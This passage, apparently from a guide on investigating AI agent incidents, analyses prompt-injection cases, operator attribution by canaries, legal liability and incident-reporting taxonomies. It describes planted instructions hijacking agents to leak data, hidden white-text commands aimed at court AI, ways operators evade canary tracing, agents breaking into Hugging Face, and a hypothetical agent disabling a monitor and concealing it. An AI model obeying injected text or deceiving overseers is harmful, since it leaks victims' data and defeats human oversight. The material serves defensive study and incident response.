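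### Salesloft Drift, where nobody deceived an agent

Attackers can use an AI agent's access without influencing its behaviour. Drift, made by the sales-software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on business websites. It held tokens, a kind of access key, for its customers' accounts with Salesforce, which stores their sales records. In August 2025 attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, used them to log in to those accounts and exported data. Google estimated that the campaign may have affected more than 700 organisations.

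The attackers were impostors who connected under Drift's identity. Nobody wrote an instruction for the agent to read, and the agent did not perform the theft. The difficulty for a victim is actor attribution, which requires separating the attackers' sessions from the agent's routine ones. Anderson's signs of a masquerader, such as unusual hours and large volumes of data, suit this problem much better than the purchasing case.

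Revoking the tokens shut the attackers out, whereas new keys would not stop a coding agent from acting on the next planted error report.

### How often injections succeed

Google's researchers searched public web pages for prompt injections and found that the number they judged malicious rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace the number would roughly triple in a year, though two readings three months apart are poor evidence of a lasting trend. The figure also counts only the injections present on pages, so it doesn't show how many agents read those pages and followed the injected instructions.

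Very few compromises have been confirmed, despite that increase. Researchers produced the EchoLeak, ServiceNow and Sentry results. Attackers did real damage through Nx and Drift, but not by deceiving an agent into giving them access. There is no evidence that the planted memories had any effect. That leaves Cline, where the title is probably connected to the stolen key, though this is unconfirmed. The log-reading agent that a Check Point executive described to Clubic may be another example, but his brief account is the only public evidence. The Hugging Face break-in, one of the most widely reported agent incidents of 2026, involved misaligned agents and no injected text from an outsider.

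The list may be short because successful hijackings are rare. The Nx figures give this some support, since an attacker who could already use coding agents got most of what he wanted by simpler means. Victims may also fail to recognise hijackings. Bargury could read the original Cline title only because an independent archive had copied it before the writer changed it. A company's own mailboxes and contract folders have no such archive, and many agents' logs omit the text that would identify an injection. The confirmed cases are best treated as a minimum, and an investigator should not derive a prior probability from them.

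### The cases by class

Demonstrations appear under the class they would have in a real attack, because the researchers often had permission to test the system or used their own copy.

| Case | Attack or demonstration | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, triage agent | Attack | Deceived insider (probable) | A stranger's issue title gave orders to an agent that could run commands |
| Cline, tampered release | Attack | Impostor | Someone published with a stolen key, after Cline had removed the agent |
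| Nx, coding agents | Attack | Impostor | The malware already had the developer's access and used the agents as tools |
| Sentry | Demonstration | Deceived insider | A planted error report led agents to run an outsider's command with developers' permissions |
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | Deceived insider | An outsider's email could make Copilot disclose files that the sender could not open |
| ServiceNow | Demonstration | Deceived insider, or neither if an employee wrote the text | Planted text could borrow the rights of a more privileged user |
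| Text planted in memory | Commercial practice | Neither, on present evidence | No particular harmful action has yet been traced to the text |
| Salesloft Drift | Attack | Impostor | Attackers used the agent's stolen tokens, and the agent itself did nothing |

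## Identifying the attacker and dividing responsibility

Classifying Cline's triage agent as a probable deceived insider does not identify the person who deceived it. Evidence that an agent was hijacked, such as its context and the results of a replay, comes mostly from the deployer's own systems. Evidence of who wrote the injected text usually has to come from other organisations, which may refuse to share it or may never have kept it.

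### From the injected text to a person

In the purchasing case, investigators would trace the hidden sentence to the price list, then to the account that sent the file, and finally to whoever was using that account. The manufacturer can do the first part without help, using the original attachment and the email's headers, which identify the sending server. To find out who was using the account, it needs the supplier, whose login records might show that someone signed in to the sales mailbox from an unfamiliar location. In that case, the supplier would be investigating an impostor while the manufacturer investigated a deceived insider, and each would need the other's records.

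The team's confidence falls with each step in tracing the attacker. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that the sentence arrived with the attachment. Given that, it is 80 per cent sure that an intruder used the supplier's mailbox, and given both, 50 per cent sure of the intruder's identity. Overall, the team is then only 38 per cent sure that it has identified the right person.

In many cases, investigators can't trace the instruction to a person. If the agent read it on a public web page, anyone who could post there might have written it, and only the site's owner has the logs. If it came from an anonymous account, investigators need the platform to disclose who registered the account. Wording is poor evidence of authorship because attackers copy each other. The issue title aimed at Cline came from Khan's public tests, so an investigator who traced the text to its earliest author would have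 accused Khan, the researcher who reported the flaw.

The attacker is even harder to find when the attack passes through other agents. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites research finding that investigators lack methods for telling when one agent has created another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that when agents trigger each other's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers and is hard to attribute cleanly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* warns that attackers can deliberately involve as many links in the chain as possible, so that no single one looks responsible.

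Courts have so far punished people whose names were on the document. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes a self-represented man in Connecticut who hid instructions to AI systems in a July 2026 court filing by putting them in white type. The judge noticed them on a printout and ordered him to file on paper and in person from then on. In *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, Bush and Gray (2026) say this is apparently the first US decision to sanction someone for a prompt injection aimed at a court. A Brazilian labour court had already fined two lawyers about $16,000 for a similar trick.

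Neither case was a hijacking, because no agent followed the text. The Connecticut court does not run AI on its filings, and the Brazilian court's software detected the passage before the model processed it. The judges could still act because they were punishing the attempt, and a court filing identifies its author.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

Sometimes an investigator can see what an agent is doing but not who runs it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) describes this as an attribution gap. The harmed party sees the agent's messages or requests. The vendor hosting the model has logs linking every model call to a customer's account, but it cannot tell which session did the harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the attack traffic offered no standard way to identify OpenAI, and the companies made the connection only when their separate investigations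 converged.

The proposed protocol gives the agent something distinctive to read, called a canary, and then looks for it in the vendor's logs:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, secretly chooses one or more canaries and places them in content the agent will read, for example a reply to its message.
2. It notes when the agent read the content, then sends the canaries and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
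3. Each vendor searches the model inputs it logged during that window and ranks the sessions by how many canaries they contain.
4. The vendor warns or suspends the matching account, or returns the candidates for investigation under legal process.

An invented reference code is enough to identify the operator, meaning whoever deployed the agent, if the operator isn't hiding. In the tests, searches recovered every code placed in a conversation or in the web servers used for hacking exercises. Codes in ordinary web pages were recovered less reliably because software often discards part of a page before the model reads it. When a language model extracted the page content, codes in the eight most durable placements still survived more than 60 per cent of the time.

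An operator who wants to avoid detection can strip out such codes. For these operators, Chocron and colleagues use properties of the content itself, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout. Many sessions share any one property, so the vendor looks for several of the chosen ones together. With five canaries, the results were:

| Setting | Needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions matched |
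|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The false-match rate in the last column is a serious problem for a busy vendor. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active in the window, a rate of 1.5 per cent would produce about 150 false matches. Using nine canaries and requiring six of them for a match cut the rate to 0.20 per cent, or about 20 false matches, but the vendor then found only 79 per cent of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the output as a list for review, not as proof.

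The protocol works only for models that a vendor hosts, and only if that vendor keeps logs and cooperates. The authorised body also has to reach the agent while it is still running. The test conversations were synthetic, and the hacking results come from 15 custom challenges. In two of the three settings, the marked material was longer than the unmarked material, which may have made the canaries easier to find.

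The protocol's main limit in a hijacking is that it identifies the operator rather than the attacker. If the purchasing agent had sent abusive emails to strangers, a perfect trace would lead them to the manufacturer, which is another victim. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the operator's account remains responsible for the session while the outside attacker is the "proximate cause". The account may even belong to someone whose access key an impostor stole.

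The manufacturer already knows whose agent sent its contracts, but it might adapt the method. Chocron and colleagues accept any passage as a canary if it is long enough and unique within the search window, so the manufacturer could ask its vendor to search for the hidden sentence. Matches might reveal other companies whose agents had read it. If the attacker had first tried the sentence on a hosted model, as Khan did with his own Anthropic account, a match might also lead to the attacker. This search would need a much longer window than the protocol allows, and the experiments did not cover it.

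### Who else may be responsible

The attacker bears the most blame but is often the hardest party to find. Anyone harmed by the leak, such as the suppliers whose contract terms the attacker now has, will therefore examine the responsibility of everyone else involved.

| Party in the purchasing case | Argument for responsibility | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, who hid the sentence | Caused the leak on purpose | None of substance, if the identification is right |
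| Deployer, the manufacturer | Gave the agent the folder and an outside mailbox | An outsider abused that access |
| Model developer | Sold a model with a known weakness | Did not choose what the agent could reach |
| Tool supplier, whose software opened the file | Passed on text that no human reader could see | The tool worked as advertised |
| User, the buyer | Started the task | Asked only for a price comparison |

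*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places most of the burden on the software that coordinates the model and its tools. If a tool misreports its results, that software should reject them, and it has the ultimate responsibility for shielding the user from harm. The user is still finally responsible for choosing to use the whole chain. This division fits a hijacking badly because no agent can dependably recognise planted false information. The duty therefore has to fall on whoever decided what the agent could do once it had accepted such information, and the buyer didn't make that decision.

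*Acting with AI* (2026) offers a better test, using the case of an agent that publishes a personal attack on a critic. The operator's liability depends on how much autonomy it knowingly granted and whether it ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer may be primarily liable if its system allowed publication without detailed permissions or human review. The manufacturer made a similar omission by letting its agent email outsiders without review.

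Juries may not divide fault so carefully. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that mock jurors assigned fault to the AI system itself in 39.6 per cent of usable responses about a leaked manuscript and 37.1 per cent of those about lost data. In the study's second phase, blame moved from the AI system to the victim or the user, even after the researchers allowed for proportional rescaling. A company that reports only that "the agent did it" may therefore expose its own employee to blame.

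In June 2026, a German court gave users more protection by holding Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejecting the defence that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The case concerned published summaries rather than a hijacking, but the manufacturer would struggle to argue that its buyer should have supervised emails she didn't know about.

Lawyers quoted in The Indian Express's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* expect that several companies could face claims over a single incident and then sue each other. The division of fault might then depend as much on the contracts between the companies as on what happened.

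### Would a comparable model have resisted?

Calling a hijacked agent "not careless" implies that a reasonable choice of model would not have prevented the harm. The manufacturer would have a weak case if it had chosen a model that attackers could fool much more easily than similar ones. Published attack success rates from 2026 allow a rough comparison of models.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
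|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average per query | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |

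The figures from Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI systems, appear in the Opus 5 system card, as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, which gives the Astra figure. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures from that model's system card.

The two very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that rates from different tests are not comparable. The ranking of models can also change from one test to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna resisted slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's tests, while Gray Swan found the other versions less robust than Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra with the same kind of automated attacker that it used in the evaluation.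 That matters because, according to Anthropic, human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker can send the same price list to hundreds of companies, or a new version every month. But investigators can't calculate the risk of many attempts from the risk of one. If each attempt on Opus 4.8 had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 7.2 per cent of the time. The benchmark's figure is 5.5 per cent, probably because it mixes attacks that work easily with others that hardly ever do.

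The setting in which an agent runs can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding environment, according to VentureBeat, despite its poor results with a graphical interface. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that extra safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts in a coding environment from 7.03 to 2.09 per cent. A deployer that switched off safeguards its vendor offered would struggle to show that it had been careful.

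Perfect scores should also be read with caution. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 3 per cent. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reached a similar conclusion about an email agent built on Opus 4.6 that had withstood 6,000 attempts, and he still advises against using such an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

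The manufacturer's team can test its choice of model more directly by running the same price list through other models that were available for the work at the time. If most of them ignore the hidden sentence, the manufacturer should explain why it chose or kept a more vulnerable one. But the attacker may have tuned the sentence to the deployed model, so the other models' resistance would be weaker evidence of a poor choice than it seems.

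### Did the agent need all of its access?

An injection can leak data only if the agent reads text from outsiders, can open private material and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of leak, even if the model follows every injected instruction. A deployer that gave an agent all three without needing to was therefore careless, however well the model scored on benchmarks.

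The purchasing agent needed to read the supplier's price list and contract. It did not need every other supplier's contract, or the ability to email anyone outside the company, because the summary was for the buyer. By this test the manufacturer was careless, even if every available model would have followed the hidden sentence.

An agent that answers suppliers' questions about their contracts is a harder case because its work involves all three. The deployer could still limit it to the contract of the supplier who is asking, or have a person approve attachments. Human approval takes time, and staff who approve hundreds of harmless messages may stop reading them. If an attack got through despite such precautions, it would be fair to describe the deployer as "not careless".

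### Acts outside the agent's authority

Agency law governs people who act for someone else, known as the principal, and lawyers apply it to software mostly by analogy. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), an agent's actual authority covers what the principal indicated and whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. A human agent who exceeds that authority becomes liable for those acts. The buyer did not ask the purchasing agent to send any contracts outside the company, and comparing prices didn't require it, so the leak was outside the agent's authority.

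That may help the manufacturer. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a US rule that makes principals liable for an agent's wrongful acts if the acts were within its actual authority or the principals later ratify them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that principals trying to escape liability typically argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its limits. If the agent were human, the victim could then sue the agent. Software has no money and cannot be a defendant, so the same argument would leave the other suppliers with a claim only against an unknown attacker. That is a good reason not to apply the rule to software unchanged. *Governing AI Agents* says it is not applying agency law directly, but suggests that a comparable rule could impose liability on those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

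The suppliers could also rely on vicarious liability, which makes a principal liable for harm its agent causes to others. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that the harm must fall within the scope of the agency relationship. The manufacturer would argue that leaking contracts was not part of the agent's job, and the suppliers would reply that the agent leaked them while handling contracts, as it was assigned to do.

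The attacker also did not become the agent's principal by giving it an order. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a standard account in which a principal can assess the agent's performance, instruct it and end the relationship. The attacker gave the agent only one instruction, while the manufacturer could have withdrawn the agent's mailbox at any time.

A different doctrine, apparent authority, applies when an outsider reasonably believes that an agent is authorized to act. If injected text made the purchasing agent accept a price rise, an innocent supplier might be able to enforce it against the manufacturer, but a supplier who wrote the text could not. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes verifiable credentials that would let outsiders check an agent's permissions. These would reveal an agent exceeding its recorded limits, but not a hijacked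 agent acting within them, because its credentials would still be genuine.

The software supplier may be liable too. PYMNTS reports that a US court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that a screening tool made by Workday, a human-resources software company, acted as an agent of the employers using it. Under that theory, claimants could sue the vendor directly.

### Foreseeable crimes and known weaknesses

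Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and foreseeable harm resulting from the breach. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that foreseeability is a difficulty in claims against people who use AI agents, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt. The paper predicts that this difficulty will shrink as the risks become common knowledge.

Prompt injection may already have reached that point. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. A company that deployed the purchasing agent in 2026 could hardly claim it had no warning about hostile documents, even if it could not have predicted this particular one.

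The manufacturer's better argument is that the attacker's crime was an intervening or superseding cause, meaning that it broke the link between the manufacturer's carelessness and the harm. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects courts to disagree, with some treating misuse of an AI system as an intervening cause and others treating it as foreseeable. *Operational Agency*, which mainly concerns copyright, argues that a malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, but that a developer that carelessly built an easily exploited tool may still share liability. The same reasoning would count against a deployer that gave its agent a mailbox it didn't need, because protection against outside attackers is one of the main reasons to restrict an agent's access.

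Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother claims that a company's chatbots were responsible for her son's suicide. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the court let her claims proceed because they concerned allegedly defective features of a product. That decision dealt with physical harm to a person, so it is of limited help to a company whose contracts leaked. Mondaq says it is unclear whether failing to test for prompt injection would be treated as negligence, as product liability or under some future law.

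A developer could argue that it warned its customers and that every language model has this weakness. A claimant could respond that a safer design was possible, citing the Gray Swan results, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Opus 5. The comparison would help the claimant only if Opus 5 existed when the developer sold GPT-5.6 Sol, and if resistance on the benchmark predicted resistance to the actual attack.

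The European Union will soon make some of these claims easier. According to the website Agent Liability, a revised directive will extend strict product liability to AI systems from 9 December 2026, so claimants won't have to prove fault. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so the manufacturer couldn't use it to recover its own losses.

### Whose intent counts

Intent is hard to apply to software, but some offences require it, including those under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute. According to law firms cited by The Indian Express, no court has decided how to determine intent when an AI program causes an intrusion.

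The closest court decision concerned a different part of the statute. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on customers' accounts. A district court granted an injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it in August. Ballard Spahr (2026) quotes the appeals court's reasoning that the statute "contemplates access by a person", and the JOLT Digest summarises the result as holding that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers.

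If courts extended this reasoning to hijacked agents, the buyer would be the person who accessed eleven contracts, even though she never asked for that access. The decision doesn't require this result. As the law firm ZwillGen explains, the court decided only, at an early stage of the case, that these facts did not establish access by Perplexity. Amazon's customers had also asked for the agent's help, whereas nobody at the manufacturer wanted the contracts sent.

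In a hijacking, a court can examine the intent of the person who wrote the injected text, regardless of any conclusion about the agent. Prosecutors would still have to prove who wrote it. Intent matters less in claims against the deployer and developer, because negligence depends on how much care they took and strict product liability depends on whether the product was defective.

### Whether "compromised" excuses too much

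The strict use of the word "compromised" has a political drawback. It directs attention to an outsider who may never be found, so a careless company has good reason to prefer it to "negligent". When the deceived insider is an employee, the word can at least protect a person who acted in good faith. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, so the word instead protects the company that deployed it.

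An incident's class identifies what caused the action, while liability concerns who should have prevented it and who should pay. Finding that an impersonator deceived the Arup employee does not settle whether Arup should have required a second person to approve a $25 million transfer. If the manufacturer recorded its leak only as negligence, it might fix the agent's permissions but never warn the supplier that an intruder had access to its mailbox.

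The two questions affect each other in court. A deployer blaming an intervening crime needs the finding that an outsider caused the leak, and the suppliers suing it need the finding that the agent had an outside mailbox for no good reason. Hogan Lovells notes that audit trails and records of human review can affect whether causation arguments end early or continue into costly discovery. The team should therefore preserve records of the agent's permissions and the reasons for granting them as carefully as the hidden sentence, even though those records may be used against its employer.

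## Reporting the incident and choosing the response

The manufacturer may have to describe the leak to a data-protection regulator, an insurer, its suppliers and the databases that companies use to compare incidents. Each has its own categories, most of them written for human actors. A team that concludes that an intruder in the supplier's mailbox wrote the hidden sentence, and that the sentence caused the agent to send the contracts, can lose that finding just by filling in the form.

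### Coding the leak in VERIS

VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, supplies the categories for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) describes a record as covering the actors, their actions, the assets involved, and whether those assets lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. Here the contracts lost confidentiality, but the actors and actions are harder to code.

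Verizon's *VERIS Actors* divides actors into external, internal and partner. The intruder is external. The supplier is a partner, but Verizon doesn't treat a partner as the actor if an attacker only used it as a route. The supplier would be the actor if it had initiated the incident, for example if its own sales manager had written the sentence. Internal actors are employees, contractors, interns and other staff, so the category doesn't include AI agents. Verizon mentioned an AI actor only as a joke, when it said it would not add "Evil AGI" to the list in 2024.

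This gap matters little for a hijacked agent, because the team can record the outsider as the actor. Nobody directs a misaligned agent, so the team would have to name its own staff, the model's vendor or, since the external category includes "random chance", an external actor. The last choice would give the misaligned agent the same actor code as the hijacked one. VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) also provides an "unknown" code for when the analyst has no idea which category applies, which suits the first days of an investigation.

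Filing a hijacked agent as an internal actor would make the hijacking hard to distinguish from mistakes such as misdirected emails. In Verizon's 2024 data, internal actors accounted for 35 per cent of breaches, and 73 per cent of those breaches were errors.

None of VERIS's action categories fits the incident exactly. VERIS reserves "social" actions for deception of people, which covers the Arup employee but not the agent. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which maps VERIS onto other schemes, describes pretexting, a social action, as dialogue that relies on an invented scenario. "Misuse" applies only to parties the organisation trusts, which excludes the intruder. That leaves "hacking", which VERIS's *Threat Actions* defines as intentional access without authorisation that gets round logical security mechanisms. It lists SQL injection as an example. The guidance separates hacking from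 misuse by how the actor obtained access, and the intruder obtained his illegitimately. This supports choosing "hacking" even though the injected sentence arguably got round no mechanism, since the agent's permissions allowed every step.

The same trick is classified as social when it works on an employee but as hacking, along with the use of stolen passwords, when it works on an agent. The team should record in the notes field that the agent was a deceived insider.

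VERIS is also poorly suited to recording the manufacturer's own carelessness. Its "error" category excludes deliberate decisions that later prove unwise, such as giving the agent an outside mailbox, and it does not list someone as an actor if their only role was a contributory error. A correct record could therefore omit the agent's permissions, unless granting them broke a company policy. In that case, the person who granted them would be an internal actor.

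The record doesn't capture the order of events either, though the maintainers of VERIS are considering adding this in version 2.0. For now, the record can list an injection and a leak without showing that the agent read the price list first.

The compromise of the supplier's mailbox was a separate breach. Verizon's *This framework ain't big enough for the both of us* advises companies to code such incidents from their own standpoint as victims, while Verizon's researchers create two linked entries. Here one entry would describe an impostor at the supplier and the other a deceived insider at the manufacturer, which is clearer than combining them.

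### MITRE ATLAS, the OECD and MIT

ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, fits the hijacking better. The hidden sentence is indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), which PromptRiskDB's *Indirect* describes as injection through a separate data channel that the model reads. The emails fall under AML.T0086, which MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* defines as sending sensitive data to an adversary through an agent's tool as part of an apparently legitimate action.

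The team needs both codes, because AML.T0086 also covers malicious tools and doesn't by itself identify an injection. Neither code fits a misaligned agent naturally, since both presuppose an adversary. An analyst who has only the mail log might still choose AML.T0086 and so record an attacker nobody has found. Anthropic says MITRE's better-known ATT&CK catalogue doesn't yet cover autonomous actions by AI-directed attackers.

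*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's 29 reporting criteria, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory criterion is how the AI system relates to the incident. "Direct cause" means that a malfunction or erroneous output was the primary reason for the incident. A reporter could easily choose it for either a hijacked agent or a misaligned one. "Intentional misuse" includes malicious use of a system that works as intended. This category is closer to a hijacking, but it also covers a dishonest user.

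Perset and colleagues allow several answers and an "other" option, so the team could select "direct cause" and add "instructions injected by an outsider". The team can explain the rest in the mandatory description and include the replay in the optional field for steps to reproduce the incident. Free text helps someone reading one report, but it makes hijackings difficult to count across thousands of reports.

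The causal taxonomy in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* has three fields: entity, intent and timing. MIT designed it for risks, but the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, also applies it to incidents. The timing here is clearly post-deployment. The entity could be the AI, which sent the emails, or the human who wrote the sentence. Under the taxonomy, an outcome is intentional if it was expected in pursuit of a goal. The intruder expected the leak, but the manufacturer did not.

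Coding the leak as "AI, intentional" makes it look like misalignment, "AI, unintentional" like a mistake, and "human, intentional" like misuse by the buyer. "Human, intentional" is the best choice if the team also uses MIT's separate domain taxonomy, which puts attacks on AI systems in subdomain 2.2 and AI pursuing its own goals in subdomain 7.1.

| Scheme | Hijacked agent | Misaligned agent | Where the two can merge |
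|---|---|---|---|
| VERIS | External actor, hacking | No clear actor | Actor, if someone codes misalignment as random chance |
| ATLAS | AML.T0051.001 and AML.T0086 | No natural code | AML.T0086, if chosen from the mail log alone |
| OECD | Direct cause, with injection specified | Direct cause | Link between the AI system and the incident |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human, intentional, post-deployment | AI, intentional, post-deployment | Entity, if the coder names the agent |
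| MIT domain taxonomy | 2.2 | 7.1 | Kept apart |

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses "misaligned agent actions" for harm from prompt injections, misaligned instructions and accumulated errors. This broad term is convenient for discussing safeguards, but a company that received an incident report with this label would not know whether to look for an attacker.

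### When the cause changes the duty to report

Supplier contracts usually contain names, contact details and signatures, so the leak probably exposed personal data. If it did, and the manufacturer is in the EU, Article 33 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires the company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

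This duty does not depend on the cause of the incident. The European Data Protection Board's *Personal data breaches* defines a breach as a security incident leading to "accidental or unlawful" loss or disclosure, among other harms, so hijacking, misalignment and mistakes can all qualify. The cause can still affect the risk assessment. For example, contracts sent by mistake to a law firm that confirms it has deleted them pose less risk than the same contracts sent to a thief.

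Seventy-two hours may be too short for a full replay, especially if the team has to reconstruct several sessions. Article 33 allows a company to supply information in phases. *Notification of data breaches*, from the Greek regulator HDPA, lists the cause among the contents of a notification but allows for some information being unavailable at first. The manufacturer's first notice could therefore state what left the company, when and to which address, and describe the injection as a suspected cause under test. Calling the leak an "AI malfunction" on the first day would be premature. Even if the company decides it need not notify, the GDPR requires it to document the facts, effects and remedial action.

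The deadline may change. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises a proposal to allow 96 hours and focus on higher-risk breaches. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026), the proposal had not become law as of 20 August 2026.

The EU AI Act also ties reporting to harm. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A prompt injection that caused one of these harms would count, just as a model's own failure would.

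For high-risk systems, the duty to report falls mainly on the provider. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* says the Council's January 2026 draft set 2 December 2027 as a starting date for the high-risk rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the final law uses that date for some duties and 2 August 2028 for others. The purchasing agent is unlikely to be high-risk anyway, since the Act focuses on uses such as hiring, credit and policing.

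The cause of an incident matters much more for one of the reporting triggers in California's SB 53. The law requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Three of its four categories require actual harm, including loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth applies even if no one is hurt, and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets large developers and gives them 72 hours to report.

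The contracts leak would trigger neither state law, because the manufacturer doesn't develop frontier models and nobody was physically harmed. But if a frontier developer's own agent disabled a monitor and concealed what it had done, the developer might call the event an ordinary attack because an outsider's text had caused it. California's wording doesn't expressly exempt deception caused by an injection, and a developer that accepted this explanation without a replay could fail to report a misaligned model.

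If the same price list hijacked agents in several countries, each government would have to decide when to involve the others. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, find that no operational criteria exist for this decision and propose a common framework. Reporting systems may not fit together easily, since existing proposals have different and sometimes conflicting designs and goals (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 2025).

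### Insurance claims

IBM (2026) puts the average loss from a prompt injection incident at $5.89 million. Insurance may not cover the loss if the policy wording assumes a human victim. Crime policies commonly cover "social engineering" losses, in which a fraudster deceives an employee into transferring money. An agent is not an employee in the ordinary sense, and the manufacturer lost contracts rather than money.

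A cyber policy is more likely to cover the cost of investigating the leak and notifying people. However, a requirement for "unauthorised access" could cause a dispute, because the outsider had no authority but the agent's login was authorised. The manufacturer should check whether the policy's definitions cover software acting for the company. It should give the insurer the sequence of events as well as the incident's class, because "compromised insider" alone could suggest a stolen password or a dishonest employee.

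### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Main repair | What a wrong repair could leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | Remove the planted text and purge it from memory | With new credentials or a retrained model, the text is still there to read |
| Stolen credentials | Replace the keys and end open sessions | After a document clean-up, the outsider can still log in |
| Misaligned agent | Withdraw the model or have its developer retrain it | After the team deletes a suspect document, the model still has the same aims |
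| Mistake | Correct the instruction, permission or procedure | A replacement model may follow the same bad instruction |

Injected instructions can outlast their source and, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, spread between agents. The team therefore has to examine everything the agent wrote after it read the price list, including notes, summaries and messages to other agents.

The team can restore the agent's memory from a copy made before the first contaminated session. This removes even contaminated notes that have been reworded beyond recognition, but it also erases legitimate notes made since then. Deleting contaminated notes individually keeps the legitimate ones, but works only if the team finds every reworded copy. For a purchasing agent, losing a few weeks of notes is probably acceptable if it leaves the memory clean, provided the team has saved the contaminated version as evidence.

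A deployer usually can't retrain a model that a vendor hosts. If the evidence points to misalignment, the manufacturer can switch to another model and send the developer its transcripts and replay results. Keeping the finding private could leave other customers of the same model exposed. If the manufacturer reported a hijacking as misalignment, the developer would look for a fault in the model while the intruder could keep sending documents from the supplier's mailbox.

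Tighter permissions are worth having whatever caused the incident. IBM reports that 92 per cent of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls, although this doesn't show that the missing controls caused the breaches.

Limiting the agent's permissions can't prevent every harm, though. If the manufacturer removed the agent's outside mailbox and left the price list in the folder, the agent could no longer send contracts to the intruder. But a planted sentence could still distort the summary the buyer reads, for instance by making a price rise look like a discount.

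### Acting before the cause is known

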